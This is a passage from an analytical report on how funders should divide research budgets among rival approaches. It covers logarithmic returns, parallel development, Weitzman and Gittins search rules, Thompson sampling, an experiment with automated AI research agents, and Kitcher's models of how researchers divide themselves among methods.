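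He also concluded that tractability may matter less than importance and neglectedness. If a problem needs a million times the work done so far instead of ten times, ln(y/z) rises only from 2.3 to 13.8, so the benefit per dollar falls by a factor of six. Importance and neglectedness can easily differ by factors of thousands. This is convenient, since a problem's difficulty is usually the hardest thing to guess.

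But the conclusion assumes that the problem might turn out to be easy. For a perpetual motion machine, p is close to zero. Sending people to other stars may be possible, but not soon, so the threshold model greatly overestimates the value of current work on it. The model therefore shows only that differences in tractability are small among problems which people have good reason to think could be solved at any stage.

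### From one problem to a whole field

Most research programmes work on many problems. Cotton-Barratt argues that in this case a field's actual results, not just its expected results, should grow roughly with the logarithm of its resources. He assumes that the problems' difficulties are spread over several orders of magnitude, that harder problems are no more valuable than easier ones, and that no single discovery is worth far more than the rest.

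Suppose a field has ten problems that cost about $1 million each, ten that cost $10 million and ten that cost $100 million. If researchers start with the easiest, the first $10 million solves ten problems, the next $100 million solves ten more, and the last ten take another $1 billion. Each later group brings the same benefit as the one before it but costs ten times as much.

Researchers don't know the difficulties in advance, so he also considers two extremes. If they knew how hard every problem was, they would take problems in order of benefit per dollar, and returns would still be roughly logarithmic over a middle range. If they knew nothing about the difficulties, they might work on every problem at once. He tested this second case in a spreadsheet with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before. Marginal returns fell by a factor of 1.4 as spending rose from 1,000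 units to 2,000, whereas logarithmic returns would have given a factor of 2. With 200 problems the factor was 1.9, so the difference was mostly due to the field running out of problems.

Cotton-Barratt's evidence from real fields is indirect. If resources grow exponentially and returns are logarithmic, output should grow linearly. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher claimed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries followed this pattern, and Cotton-Barratt adds that US approvals of new drugs have too. He also cites manufacturing, where costs tend to fall by a fixed percentage each time production doubles, and surveys in which quality of life rises roughly with the logarithm of consumption. But linear growth has many possible causes, and he accepts that the drug figures may not be entirely due to researchers making the easy discoveries first. The manufacturing example also needs extra assumptions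 about how firms learn.

If the law holds, estimates are easy to make. For example, if total resources for medical research grow by 3% a year and the research adds six months to healthy life expectancy every decade, each doubling of resources adds about 14 months. The law is least reliable for very new and very old fields. Roland Wagner-Döbler found that the number of first-rate contributors rose with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with the square root of the total in young ones. A square root corresponds to an η of 0.5, which would justify concentrating the budget more than logarithmic returns do. However, counting good contributors is a doubtful way to measure progress.

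### Which opportunities give logarithmic returns?

*Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* derives returns from the opportunities available to a funder. Suppose that the funder takes the best ones first, and that the amount it can spend at a cost-effectiveness of at least q is proportional to q^(−α). After it spends E, the best remaining opportunity has a cost-effectiveness proportional to E^(−1/α). This is the constant-elasticity curve with η = 1/α. Returns are logarithmic only when α is 1, which means that halving the minimum cost-effectiveness the funder accepts doubles the amount it can spend. If halving the minimum quadruples that amount, η is 0.5.

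Cotton-Barratt first replied that the two models assumed different distributions. The post's author showed that the spreadsheet example was the case where α is 1, and Cotton-Barratt agreed. They still didn't know which value of α was realistic. Cotton-Barratt thought his model suited the difficulty of important breakthroughs, but he thought a funder who advertises for proposals may find a lot of mediocre research to fund. He also noted that if other funders have already taken the best opportunities, the remaining ones may be about equally good, so returns diminish slowly.

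The choice can make a large difference. In 2021 Open Philanthropy used an η of 0.375 for GiveWell's grants, so doubling the budget lowers marginal value by 23%. It later described logarithmic returns as its default for grantmaking, under which the same doubling halves marginal value.

*Charity Cost-Effectiveness Really Does Follow a Power Law* fitted a power law to cost-effectiveness estimates for 93 health programmes. The best fit had an α of 1.11, which implies an η of 0.9, or nearly logarithmic returns. But a log-normal distribution, which has fewer extreme values, fitted just as well. Errors in the estimates also make programmes look more different than they are. In simulations with very large errors, a true α of 1.8 looked like 1.11, so η could be as low as 0.56. Health programmes may also be a poor guide to research projects.

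### Measured returns to research

Economists have tried to measure the returns to research directly. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that research effort was rising while output per researcher fell sharply in every area examined. Doubling the density of computer chips at the usual pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

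Such studies often use an equation from the economist Charles Jones:

growth rate of A = θA^(−β)I^λ

Here A is the level of technology, I is research effort and θ is a constant. β measures how much harder progress becomes as technology improves, and λ measures how much faster progress becomes when more people work at once. The ratio r = λ/β is the long-run return. If effort grows by 10% a year for long enough, technology grows by 10r% a year.

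Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, estimated r for several areas:

| Area | Estimate of r | Uncertainty | Long-run effect of doubling research effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| US productivity | 0.25 | Standard error 0.06 | Multiplies A by 1.2 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 | Multiplies A by 1.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 90% interval 0.2 to 3.1 | Multiplies A by 2.1 |
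| Computer vision | 1.4 | 90% interval 0.8 to 2.4 | Multiplies A by 2.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 90% interval 0.5 to 3.7 | Multiplies A by 3.0 |
| Logic-problem solvers | 3.5 | 90% interval 1.3 to 6.9 | Multiplies A by 12 |

The US estimate looks precise only because it assumes that research has some effect. Research effort and productivity rose together so closely that 66 years of data held about as much information as three independent observations, and the data are consistent with measured effort having no effect at all. The chess result rests on better evidence, from hundreds of versions of one program, but the common shortcut of dividing the growth rate of output by that of effort would have given 2.4 instead of 0.83. Each of the last four rows depends on a single figure for the speed of progress.

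*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a further problem with these estimates for AI software. Computing power grew quickly over the same period, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from larger computers.

Some recent work disputes that ideas are getting harder to find. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025) used US Census data on manufacturing from 1976 to 2018 and found that returns to research had risen sharply. It also found signs that new ideas were making rivals' technology obsolete faster, so the gains didn't last as long. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, found that firms were getting more patents for each unit of research, but that their growth had slowed once patents were taken into account. These results may be more encouraging to a funder who wants discoveries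 than to one who wants economic growth.

Whether returns are logarithmic depends on how improvements in technology are valued, not on which of these values of r is right. In Jones's equation, every doubling of effort eventually multiplies technology by the same factor. If a 10% improvement is always worth the same amount, value grows with the logarithm of effort, whatever r is. If value is proportional to the level of technology, it grows faster than logarithmically. A funder therefore has to decide what an improvement is worth before using the estimates.

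### Dividing a budget between research and its use

Research also competes for money with things that already work. Cotton-Barratt reports that Max Dalton applied the threshold method to vaccines and treatments for neglected diseases, and found that well-chosen research could do more good per dollar than the best existing health charities. But a funder who spends everything on research has no money left to put the results to use.

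A group of researchers ran more than 300 million computer simulations of this choice. In each one, a funder with a fixed budget of $10 million to $1 billion first paid for 0 to 1,000 research projects. Each project produced a new programme of uncertain quality, and the funder then spent the remaining money on the best programmes available, old or new. On average, the new programmes were between 10% and 110% as cost-effective as the best existing one, depending on the scenario. The uncertainty in these simulations is about how good the result will be, while Cotton-Barratt's model has a known benefit and an unknown cost.

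For budgets of $100 million or more, the best plan put at least 52% of initial spending into research, and 64% to 72% at $1 billion. It did 23% to 56% more good than spending everything on existing programmes. Most new programmes were worse than the old ones, but the funder could ignore the failures and put all its remaining money into the best success. By the group's count, research received 1.6% of GiveWell's grant money and about 25% of Open Philanthropy's.

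The main objection in the comments was that the simulations were too optimistic about new programmes. The best existing health programmes are rare outliers, chosen from a large number already tried, so an average new one is unlikely to be even half as good. The group had already said that its recommendation would hold if the average new programme were half as good, but it had not used historical data to find the real average. That average matters because a funder that spends half its budget on research comes out ahead only if the research makes the other half do more than twice as much good per dollar.

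Another commenter expected the best research share to be lower in thoroughly explored fields, and the group agreed. The commenter also pointed out that the simulations held the budget fixed, although spending on existing programmes might attract new donors. The group thought successful research would attract even more. It was less clear about what its headline share referred to, since a footnote put research at about 29% of all the money ever spent on a cause, while a reply in the comments said the split over time should be roughly half and half.

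## When is it worth funding several approaches at once?

Suppose three approaches to the same problem each have a 30% chance of working. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one approach works is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. If all three depend on the same doubtful assumption, so that they either all work or all fail, funding all three gives the same 30% chance of success as funding one. A funder who has only the three separate estimates can't tell which case applies.

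What an approach adds is therefore its chance of working where the others fail. Most cases lie between the two extremes. For example, the approaches might share an assumption that has a 50% chance of being true, and each might have a separate 60% chance of working if it is. Each approach still has a 30% chance overall, but they overlap:

| How the approaches are related | First adds | Second adds | Third adds | Chance that at least one works |
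|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 30% | 21% | 15% | 66% |
| Share an assumption | 30% | 12% | 5% | 47% |
| Stand or fall together | 30% | 0% | 0% | 30% |

More approaches that share the assumption could never raise the total chance of success above 50%. After the first two, the funder would do better with an unrelated approach that has only a 15% chance of working, because it would add 8.7 percentage points, while a third related approach would add 4.8. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, points out that an organisation running several projects may favour certain broad technical approaches, which makes the projects overlap and lowers their combined payoff.

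Low chances of success can be a reason to fund more approaches. If a solution is worth $1 billion and each independent approach costs $10 million, the funder should keep adding approaches as long as the next one raises the chance of a solution by at least one percentage point. If each approach has an 80% chance of success, the funder should pay for three. At 30% the number rises to ten, and at 5% to 32. Scherer also found that lower chances justify more approaches. Below 1%, though, even the first approach in this example isn't worth its price.

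Diminishing returns within each approach are not enough to justify spreading money among rival approaches. Take two independent approaches that follow Kitcher's curve with k = 0.1, and $20 million to divide. If enough money would certainly make either one work, the chance of a solution is 86% however the funder divides the budget, because the chance that both fail depends only on the total:

e^(−kx) × e^(−ky) = e^(−k(x + y))

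If each approach has only a 50% chance of working with unlimited money, the split does matter. Putting everything into one approach gives a 43% chance of a solution, and an even split gives 53%. Splitting helps because any one approach might fail no matter how much money it gets.

A second success can be worth something because customers want different things. Scherer simulated this with a dartboard of 100 payoffs, most of them small and a few enormous. Each throw represented a project, and hitting the same payoff twice earned nothing extra. At $6,000 a throw, someone with perfect aim would hit 22 payoffs and stop. Someone throwing at random did best with 50 throws, though the results were erratic because they depended so much on a few huge payoffs.

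### When every part has to work

Some programmes are parts of one project. A new aircraft needs both an engine and an airframe, and success in one is useless without the other. Suppose that part i succeeds with probability cᵢxᵢ^a, where xᵢ is its share of the budget, cᵢ measures how promising it is, and a is the same for every part. If the parts are independent, the chance that they all succeed is

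(c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ) × (x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ)^a

The c's multiply the whole expression, so their effect is the same however the money is divided. The product of the x's is largest when they are equal. The best split is therefore equal, even if one part is more likely to succeed than another.

Suppose a project needs two parts to succeed, with c equal to 0.9 for one and 0.3 for the other, and a equal to 0.5 for both. An equal split gives the parts chances of 64% and 21%, and the project a 13.5% chance. Giving the more promising part three quarters of the money lowers the project's chance to 11.7%. If the same two programmes addressed separate problems of equal value, the best split would give the more promising one 90% of the money. So a funder needs to know how programmes fit together before using their chances of success to set their budget shares.

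For other return curves, the last dollar spent on each part should raise that part's chance of success by the same percentage. An increase from 10% to 11% helps the project as much as one from 80% to 88%. If programmes C and D from the earlier example were both necessary, D would get $12.5 million of the $20 million, because it responds more slowly to funding. D would get the same amount if its intrinsic prospects were 10% instead of 54%.

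A project that needs all of its parts to work can look safer than it is. If it has ten independent parts, each with an 80% chance of working, its chance of success is only about 11%.

### Starting several designs and keeping one

In the 1950s, economists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that studied development policy for the US Air Force, concluded that it may be most efficient to run parallel projects during the early, cheap stages of a programme. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) turned this idea into a mathematical model. Nelson published the best-known version of the argument in 1961, with an invented example about a fighter aircraft.

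The air force can build a prototype of any design for $10 million in 20 months. Testing the prototype then shows whether the design is good or poor. Each design has a 40% chance of being good. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months to complete, while a poor one needs another $100 million and 50 months. The air force can build several prototypes at once, but it completes only one design, choosing a good one if it has found any.

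| Prototypes | Chance of at least one good design | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected months | Cost if each month also costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| 2 | 64% | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| 3 | 78% | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| 4 | 87% | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |
| 5 | 92% | 103.9 | 42.3 | 146.2 |

Building two prototypes is faster and cheaper than building one. Each prototype costs $10 million, and a good design saves $50 million. The second prototype raises the chance of finding a good design by 24 percentage points, so its expected saving is $12 million. The third has an expected saving of only $7.2 million, but it also shortens the programme by more than four months. If each month of delay costs $1 million, three prototypes are best.

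The argument depends on early work being cheap and informative. If prototypes cost more than $12 million each, a second one would no longer pay for itself in money alone. If the test couldn't tell good designs from poor ones, or if the designs were certain to be all good or all poor, extra prototypes would be wasted. Nelson thought parallel projects made most sense when the air force wanted a large technical advance, when it was very unsure which design was best, and when prototypes cost little compared with the whole system.

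Scherer noticed that Nelson had left out the option of building one prototype at a time and starting another only if the last design was poor. With up to three attempts, this costs $80.4 million on average, less than any of the parallel plans, but takes 65.7 months. If each month of delay costs $1 million, three parallel prototypes remain the better choice. Below about $500,000 a month, building one at a time beats all five plans in the table.

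Scherer preferred to measure the harm from delay by the benefits lost in the meantime, much as Cotton-Barratt's formula does. The more valuable the result, the more the funder should pay to get it early. This is one reason the wartime and vaccine programmes funded several approaches at once.

A funder can also combine the two methods by running approaches in batches. In one of Scherer's examples, each project has a 5% chance of success, and the funder wants a 95% chance overall. The cheapest plan over six periods is to start 6 projects, then 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17, stopping after the first success. The funder would pay for about 23 projects on average. Starting ten projects in each period would raise that average to about 24, and starting all 60 at once would cost more than twice as much.

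He then considered trials that each cost $1,000 and have a 1% chance of success, roughly as in the early search for a new drug. A success brings benefits of $25,000 a year. These are the most profitable plans for different numbers of annual batches:

| Batches | Trials if none succeeds early | Chance of success | Expected years of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | 66% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 174 | 83% | 1.4 |
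| 3 | 222 | 89% | 1.7 |
| 4 | 264 | 93% | 1.9 |

Using two batches instead of one raised profits substantially, but adding a third and a fourth made little difference. Most of the benefit of waiting came from having a single chance to stop before paying for everything.

Abernathy and Rosenbloom's *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* (1969) describes three purposes of parallel work: to get better information for a later choice, to keep options open, and to guard against an unsatisfactory result. RAND's *Exploring Parallel Development in the Context of Agile Acquisition* warns that planners also have to judge technical risk accurately and manage how the separately developed parts will fit together.

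### Which approach to try first

*Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) showed that a funder who can pay for only one approach at a time should not always begin with the one that has the highest expected value.

Suppose that it costs c to investigate an option, which then turns out to be worth v with probability p and nothing otherwise. The funder will use only the best option it finds. To rank the options, imagine that the funder already has a sure alternative worth z. Investigating would improve on it by v − z with probability p, so the cost is just worth paying when

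p(v − z) = c, which gives z = v − c/p

Weitzman called z the option's reservation price. The funder should investigate the option with the highest reservation price first, and stop when its best result so far is worth more than the reservation price of every option left. Each price depends only on the option itself, so adding a new option doesn't change the order of the old ones.

Here are two options that each cost 15 to investigate:

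| Chance | Value if it works | Expected value after cost | Reservation price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 35 | 70 |
| 20% | 240 | 33 | 165 |

The 20% option goes before the 50% option, even though its expected value is lower. If it succeeds, the funder can stop, because 240 is more than the other option could offer. If the funder starts with the 50% option, it always pays for both, because even a success brings only 100, and the 20% option is worth investigating unless the funder already has at least 165. Starting with the 20% option avoids a cost of 15 one time in five, so that plan is worth 61 on average, compared with 58 for the opposite order. The plan spends an average of 15 on the 20% option and 12 on the 50% option, so the less likely option gets 56% of the expected spending.

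Weitzman's example compares two technologies for making the same product, with an interest rate of 10% per period. Alpha costs 15, takes one period, and saves either 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and has a 20% chance of saving 240 and otherwise saves nothing. By itself, alpha is worth 55.5 and omega only 19.7. Yet the best plan starts with omega and is worth 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha.

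Getting the order right adds less than 1% to the value here. Leaving out alpha would reduce the value from 56.3 to 19.7, while leaving out omega would reduce it by less than 1. So the programme that should get this year's money may be the one whose omission would reduce the value least.

Long shots do well because the funder can try something else after a disappointing result. Whether a bad outcome would be worth 0 or 30 doesn't affect the order in which the funder should try the options, as long as both values are below the reservation price. A very good outcome lets the funder skip the remaining costs. Making an option riskier without changing its average value can therefore raise its reservation price, and never lowers it.

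If every option would produce the same result, the funder should begin with the one with the highest chance of success per dollar. For example, one route might have a 20% chance of success and cost $10 million, while another has a 50% chance and costs $50 million. If the funder pays for the other route only when the first one tried fails, starting with the 20% route costs $50 million on average and starting with the 50% route costs $55 million. The total chance of success is 60% either way.

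When every part of a project has to work and each costs the same to test, it is better to start with the part most likely to fail. Suppose a project needs two parts, one with a 90% chance of working and one with a 30% chance, and each costs $10 million to test. Testing the 30% part first costs $13 million on average, because the funder tests the second part only if the first works. Testing the 90% part first costs $19 million on average.

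### Paying to learn

In Weitzman's model, the funder learns everything about an option at once, but an approach can also keep producing results for as long as someone funds it. Trying such an approach has both an immediate return and a value of information, which is the expected gain from learning something before making a later decision.

Suppose an established approach reliably produces 10 units of value a year. A new one has a 30% chance of producing 20 units a year and otherwise produces nothing, and a year's work would show which. In that first year, the new approach produces 6 units on average, 4 fewer than the established one. After that, the funder can expect 13 units a year instead of 10, because it can keep the new approach if it works and go back to the old one if it doesn't. With ten years of funding, the trial raises the expected total from 100 to 123. The trial is worthwhile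 only if at least three years of funding remain, including the trial year.

If a tenth of the first year's budget were enough to test the new approach, the total would rise to nearly 127. The cost of an informative test may therefore matter more than the chance of success in setting an early budget share.

The British statistician John Gittins studied a general version of this problem, beginning with a 1968 thesis on allocating resources in chemical research. A funder has several independent projects and can work on only one at a time. Each period of work brings some reward and some information, and projects don't change while nobody is working on them. Gittins showed that the funder can give each project a single number and always work on the one with the highest.

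A project's Gittins index is the guaranteed yearly reward that would be just as attractive as starting the project with the freedom to switch to that reward later. Let β be the value today of a reward due in a year, as a fraction of its full value, and let λ be the guaranteed reward. Taking λ for ever is worth λ/(1 − β). If the funder tries the new approach above, it either gets 20 units a year for ever or gets nothing for a year and then switches. The two choices are equally good when

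λ/(1 − β) = 0.3 × 20/(1 − β) + 0.7 × βλ/(1 − β)

which simplifies to λ = 6/(1 − 0.7β). If β is 0.9, the index is 16.2, so a patient funder should try the new approach even if the established one produces 16 units a year. If β is 0.5, the index is 9.2, and an established approach that produces 10 is the better choice. The index combines a project's expected payoff with the value of what the funder would learn, as *Gittins Allocation Indices* explains, and the method applies only when the funder discounts future rewards.

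Discounting can easily make research not worth funding. *Gittins' Index Theorem* (Singla, 2022) describes a company that makes a profit of 10 a year and could spend five years' profits on research with a 50% chance of raising its annual profit to 11. Even if the higher profit would last for ever, the research is worthwhile only if the company discounts the future by less than about 1% a year.

Early work on scheduling chemical research also found that jobs should be done one at a time if they become more likely to finish the longer they have gone on, and several at once if they become less likely to. In Cotton-Barratt's threshold model, the chance of success per dollar falls through most of the range as money is spent without producing a solution, so a funder facing several such problems should normally spread its effort across them.

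A funder who follows the Gittins index may drop the best project after some bad luck and never return to it, because the expected benefit of testing it again is too small. A funder whose main aim is to find out which approach works should therefore do more testing than the index calls for. The same problem arises in clinical trials, where rules of this type give more patients the better treatment but can leave too little evidence to show that it is better.

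### Shares that match the chance of being best

Thompson sampling is a simpler way to learn. It comes from the study of multi-armed bandits, which are named after slot machines with unknown payouts. Slivkins (2019) traces this study to work by Thompson in 1933. The funder starts with a probability distribution for how good each option might be. At each step it draws one value from each distribution, picks the option with the highest draw, and updates the distributions when it sees the result.

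The probability that an option has the highest draw equals its probability of being the best, so its share of many small grants matches that probability. The strongest argument for the proportional rule as a way to learn is that a neglected option with a real chance of being the best keeps getting some money.

In the previous example, Thompson sampling would have a 30% chance of picking the new approach each year until the first try. Over ten years this produces about 116 units on average, compared with 100 from never trying the approach and 123 from trying it immediately. Thompson sampling therefore gets most of the benefit without calculating what the information is worth.

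But like Kokotajlo's heuristic, Thompson sampling doesn't account for how much better an option might be. If the new approach could produce 200 units a year instead of 20, testing it would be much more valuable, but Thompson sampling would still pick it first only 30% of the time. The method also continues to experiment when there is no time left to use the results. In the final year, if the new approach were still untested, Thompson sampling would produce an average of 8.8 units, while using the old approach would produce 10.

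These shares are temporary. As evidence comes in, one option's probability of being best rises towards 100% while the others' fall towards zero, and the budget shifts to match. A foundation that reviews its programmes every five years may get only two or three rounds of evidence, so it has much less reason to copy the method than a website that tests thousands of page designs a day.

### Deadlines, teams and shared discoveries

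A deadline can reverse the order in which a funder should try approaches. If there is time for only one of the two options that cost 15, the 50% option is better because it has the higher expected value. Weitzman's rule doesn't show which options to choose when the funder can try only some of them, though it still gives the right order for those chosen. Weitzman expected deadlines to push funders towards less risky projects. A deadline can also force a funder to try approaches in parallel, for example if each takes four years and the answer is needed within five.

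Weitzman's and Gittins's rules also assume that a project can wait without getting worse, but research teams break up when their money stops. Suppose a funder spends two years on approach A, which has a 50% chance of working, and will start B only if A fails. Rebuilding B's team at that point would cost $10 million, so the expected cost is $5 million. Keeping the team together would cost $2 million a year, or $4 million in all. B should therefore get $2 million a year, even if its researchers achieve nothing in that time. This share reflects the cost of restarting a team, and any other approach with the same costs and a 50% chance of being needed should get the same amount.

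When projects change while they wait, the Gittins index can still be a useful guide, but following it is no longer always the best policy. No efficient general method for finding the best policy is known. *Gittins-index heuristics for research planning* (1995) lists several other features of research that the original theory leaves out: some tasks have to come before others, one task can influence another, the funder may be able to stop and invest in what it has, and some routes to success may skip some tasks.

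One programme affects another most when their approaches overlap. In the example with a shared assumption, the first approach's failure is evidence against that assumption, which lowers the second approach's chance of success from 30% to 17%. If the second approach costs $20 million and a solution is worth $100 million, the second approach is worth funding before the failure but not after it. A funder that had started both at once would have lost the chance to cancel the second. Overlap therefore reduces the value of running approaches together and increases the value of trying one of them early.

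Weitzman thought that, other things being equal, a funder should start with an option whose result would reveal a lot about the others, but he saw no simple rule for how much weight to give this. Adam (1999), in *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative*, later found reservation prices that work for a large class of cases in which the searcher learns during the search.

Successful projects can also help one another. Scherer found that running projects in sequence is better when lessons from a finished project improve the next one. The case for running projects at the same time is stronger if teams learn from each other while they work. A funder choosing between the two needs to know whether the useful lessons will come during a project or after it ends.

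### An experiment with automated researchers

There is a lot of theory about when to use a proven approach and when to explore, but according to *Exploit or Explore*, a study of scientific laboratories, little research on how innovators actually decide. AI research agents make some experiments easier, because a tester can give each agent the same budget and change only the spending rule. *PRIMESCIENTIST* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that has to divide its budget between planning experiments and running them.

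In PrimeScientist, one AI agent writes research plans and another carries them out by writing code, running experiments and analysing the results. The plans form a tree, and at each step the system selects one. If the plan is untested, the second agent runs it. If it already has results, the first agent uses them to write up to three new plans. Planning and experiments share a budget of 1.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write.

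The system selects among tested branches of the tree with probability proportional to

Q^(1/r)

where Q is the average score of the plans tested on that branch and r is the fraction of the budget left. (The exponent cannot exceed 10, and untested branches use an estimate in place of Q.) Suppose two branches have scores of 0.6 and 0.4. The system picks the better one 60% of the time at the start, 69% when half the budget is left, and 98% when a tenth is left. This is the constant-elasticity formula from earlier with η equal to r. It begins as a proportional rule and ends close to putting everything into the best option, which makes sense because new information is worth less when there is little budget left to use it.

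Yu and colleagues compared PrimeScientist with AutoResearch, a system that keeps improving a single line of work. Both used the GPT-5 model and had the same token budget:

| Type of task | Tasks | PrimeScientist's average score | AutoResearch's average score | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rediscovering AI research findings | 12 | 0.774 | 0.702 | 13.3 against 27.0 |
| Making code and systems faster, and puzzles | 8 | 0.482 | 0.443 | 10.0 against 17.5 |

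An attempt is one complete cycle of coding, experimenting and analysing. PrimeScientist needed fewer attempts than the other system on 23 of 24 tasks, including four machine-learning competitions, where each system did better on two of the four. Making fewer attempts did not save tokens, because PrimeScientist spent part of its budget on planning. PrimeScientist would be most useful where experiments use a lot of resources that the token budget doesn't count, such as computing time.

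The evidence for better results is weaker. These figures come from one run per task, and individual tasks strongly affected the averages. On the research tasks, leaving out the task with the biggest improvement reduces the lead from 0.072 to 0.027. On the second set, the whole lead comes from one puzzle on which AutoResearch scored zero. Yu and colleagues repeated six of those tasks three times with a smaller model, and the average scores were almost identical, at 0.4363 and 0.4359. PrimeScientist still made about a quarter fewer attempts.

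They also changed only the rule for choosing plans, keeping the rest of the system fixed. On six tasks with the smaller model, the rule that adapts to the remaining budget scored 0.537 on average. A rule that strongly favoured the best branch throughout scored 0.507, and choosing at random scored 0.502. A fixed rule that favoured the best branch less strongly scored lowest, at 0.452. The adaptive rule was best on three of the six tasks. It was run three times on each task, and the other rules were run twice. On some tasks, scores varied more between runs than the averages differed between rules, so the experiment gives only modest support for changing the shares as the budget runs out.

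## Do researchers divide themselves well among approaches?

So far in this report, a single funder or computer program has decided who works on what. But most researchers choose their own projects, and a funder can only influence the choice. Kitcher asked how well these separate choices would divide researchers among approaches. He concluded that researchers who care only about the truth can divide themselves badly, and that researchers who want fame may do better.

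In his story, a community of chemists wants to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can try to work it out from X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build models. Everyone agrees that the X-ray method is more likely to succeed, so every chemist uses it. But only model-building could have revealed the structure, so they still have not found it.

### The best split between two methods

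Suppose n of the N researchers use method I and the rest use method II. As in Kitcher's earlier example, both methods level off towards a ceiling and cannot both succeed, so their chances simply add up:

p₁(1 − e^(−kn)) + p₂(1 − e^(−k(N − n)))

At the best split, one more researcher would add the same amount to either method:

p₁e^(−kn) = p₂e^(−k(N − n))

Taking logarithms gives the rule for n stated earlier. It also shows that the better method should have (ln p₁ − ln p₂)/k more researchers than the other, however large the community is. If the community has fewer researchers than that, they should all use the better method.

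With 100 researchers, k at 0.05 and intrinsic prospects of 60% and 30%, the gap is about 14 people. The first 14 researchers should therefore use method I, and the remaining 86 should split evenly. The resulting 57/43 division is the best one and gives an 83.0% chance of finding the structure. A proportional split of 67/33 gives 82.1%, and putting everyone on method I gives only 59.6%, because that method's chance of success cannot exceed 60%.

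### Belief and pursuit

The chemists could all have believed in the X-ray method while some of them pursued the other one, but Kitcher thinks it is too hasty to call their failure to do so a simple mistake. Someone who aims to hold true beliefs has a reason to work on the best-supported theory, since working on a theory that is probably false will probably lead to more false beliefs. Pursuing a theory one doubts makes sense only for a member of a community in which others are already working on the favourite.

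He illustrates the danger with an invented example from the history of chemistry. Just before noon on 23 April 1787, the evidence gives 51% support to the old theory that burning releases a substance called phlogiston, and 49% to Lavoisier's new chemistry. At noon an experiment reverses the two figures. If every chemist works on whichever theory has more support, the whole field switches theories because of a shift of two percentage points.

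Kitcher also has a model for rival theories, one of which is true. If everyone works on the favourite, the field gains u₁ if it is true and loses u₁ if it is false. If the field divides, it gains a smaller amount u₂ when the true theory overcomes its known problems, which happens with probability p, and otherwise gains nothing. With q₁ and q₂ as the chances that each theory is true, dividing is better when

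pu₂ > (q₁ − q₂)u₁

If the two theories have probabilities of 51% and 49%, and p is 50%, dividing researchers between them is better as long as u₂ is more than 4% of u₁. This result depends heavily on how bad it is for a whole field to work on a false theory. If that merely gained nothing, putting everyone on the more probable theory would be worth 0.51u₁, and dividing them, at 0.5u₂, could never match it.

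### Competing for a prize

Now suppose that the chemists care only about a prize for finding the structure. If a method succeeds, each person using it is equally likely to win. A researcher's chance of winning is then the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it, and researchers switch whenever the other method offers a better chance. When both groups are large enough to come close to their ceilings, nobody wants to move once p₁/n equals p₂/(N − n), or

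n = p₁N/(p₁ + p₂)

This is the proportional rule, although nobody was aiming for it. (Kitcher's thinking owed a lot to the biologist R. A. Fisher's explanation of why animals have roughly equal numbers of sons and daughters.)

For 100 researchers the formula is only approximate. With 33 people, method II reaches only about four fifths of its potential, so a few of them do better by leaving, and the community actually settles at 72/28. Other sizes of community, with the same k and prospects, give these results:

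| Researchers | Everyone on the better method | Competing for a prize | Best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 37.9% | 37.9% (20/0) | 38.5% (17/3) |
| 40 | 51.9% | 54.7% (37/3) | 58.8% (27/13) |
| 100 | 59.6% | 81.0% (72/28) | 83.0% (57/43) |
| 400 | 60.0% | 90.0% (267/133) | 90.0% (207/193) |

Researchers seeking a prize crowd onto the favoured method because they compare the average chance of winning per person in each group, but the community's interest depends on how much one more person would add to each method's chance of success. Someone who joins a crowded method mostly lowers colleagues' chances of winning the prize. In the largest community this does no harm, because both methods already have more people than they can use.

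Kitcher claims that competition comes close to the optimum only if the methods respond quickly to effort, the weaker one isn't too weak, and the two have similar prospects. If method II's prospects were 5% instead of 30%, it should still get 25 of the 100 researchers. But the first person to try it would have a 0.24% chance of winning the prize, compared with 0.60% for staying with method I, so nobody would switch.

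A funder who wants to correct the 72/28 split has a good reason to favour method II, the less promising one. One more researcher on it raises the chance of a solution by 0.36 percentage points, against 0.08 on method I. But paying for that researcher may achieve nothing. With 29 people on method II, one of the other 28 would have a better chance of the prize on method I and would move, leaving 28 as before. A larger prize for method II works better. If success by method II paid about 60% more than success by method I, the community would settle at 57/43.

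### When nobody wants to go first

Competition can fail to divide researchers at all if a method needs a critical mass. Suppose that both methods follow Kitcher's critical-mass curve and each needs 30 researchers to reach its full prospects. A community of 100 could bring both methods to their full prospects and have a 90% chance of success. But if all 100 start on method I, each has a 0.6% chance of winning the prize, and anyone who moves alone to method II has a 0.1% chance. They therefore all stay, and the community's chance of success remains at 60%.

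Kitcher's solution relies on laboratory directors, whose students switch approaches when they do. In this example, a director with a laboratory of eight is enough to start the shift. After the move, each of the eight has a 0.66% chance of the prize, slightly better than before. Other researchers then gain by following until the split reaches 67/33, which gives the community a 90% chance of success. A funder could achieve the same effect by funding a whole group at once.

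Kitcher says that large communities are the ones at risk, but this is partly because his formula sets the critical mass at a fixed fraction of the community. If the critical mass stayed at 30 people, a researcher would gain by leaving the favourite on their own once the community had more than about 610 researchers, because each person's chance of winning with the favourite would be so small.

### The priority rule

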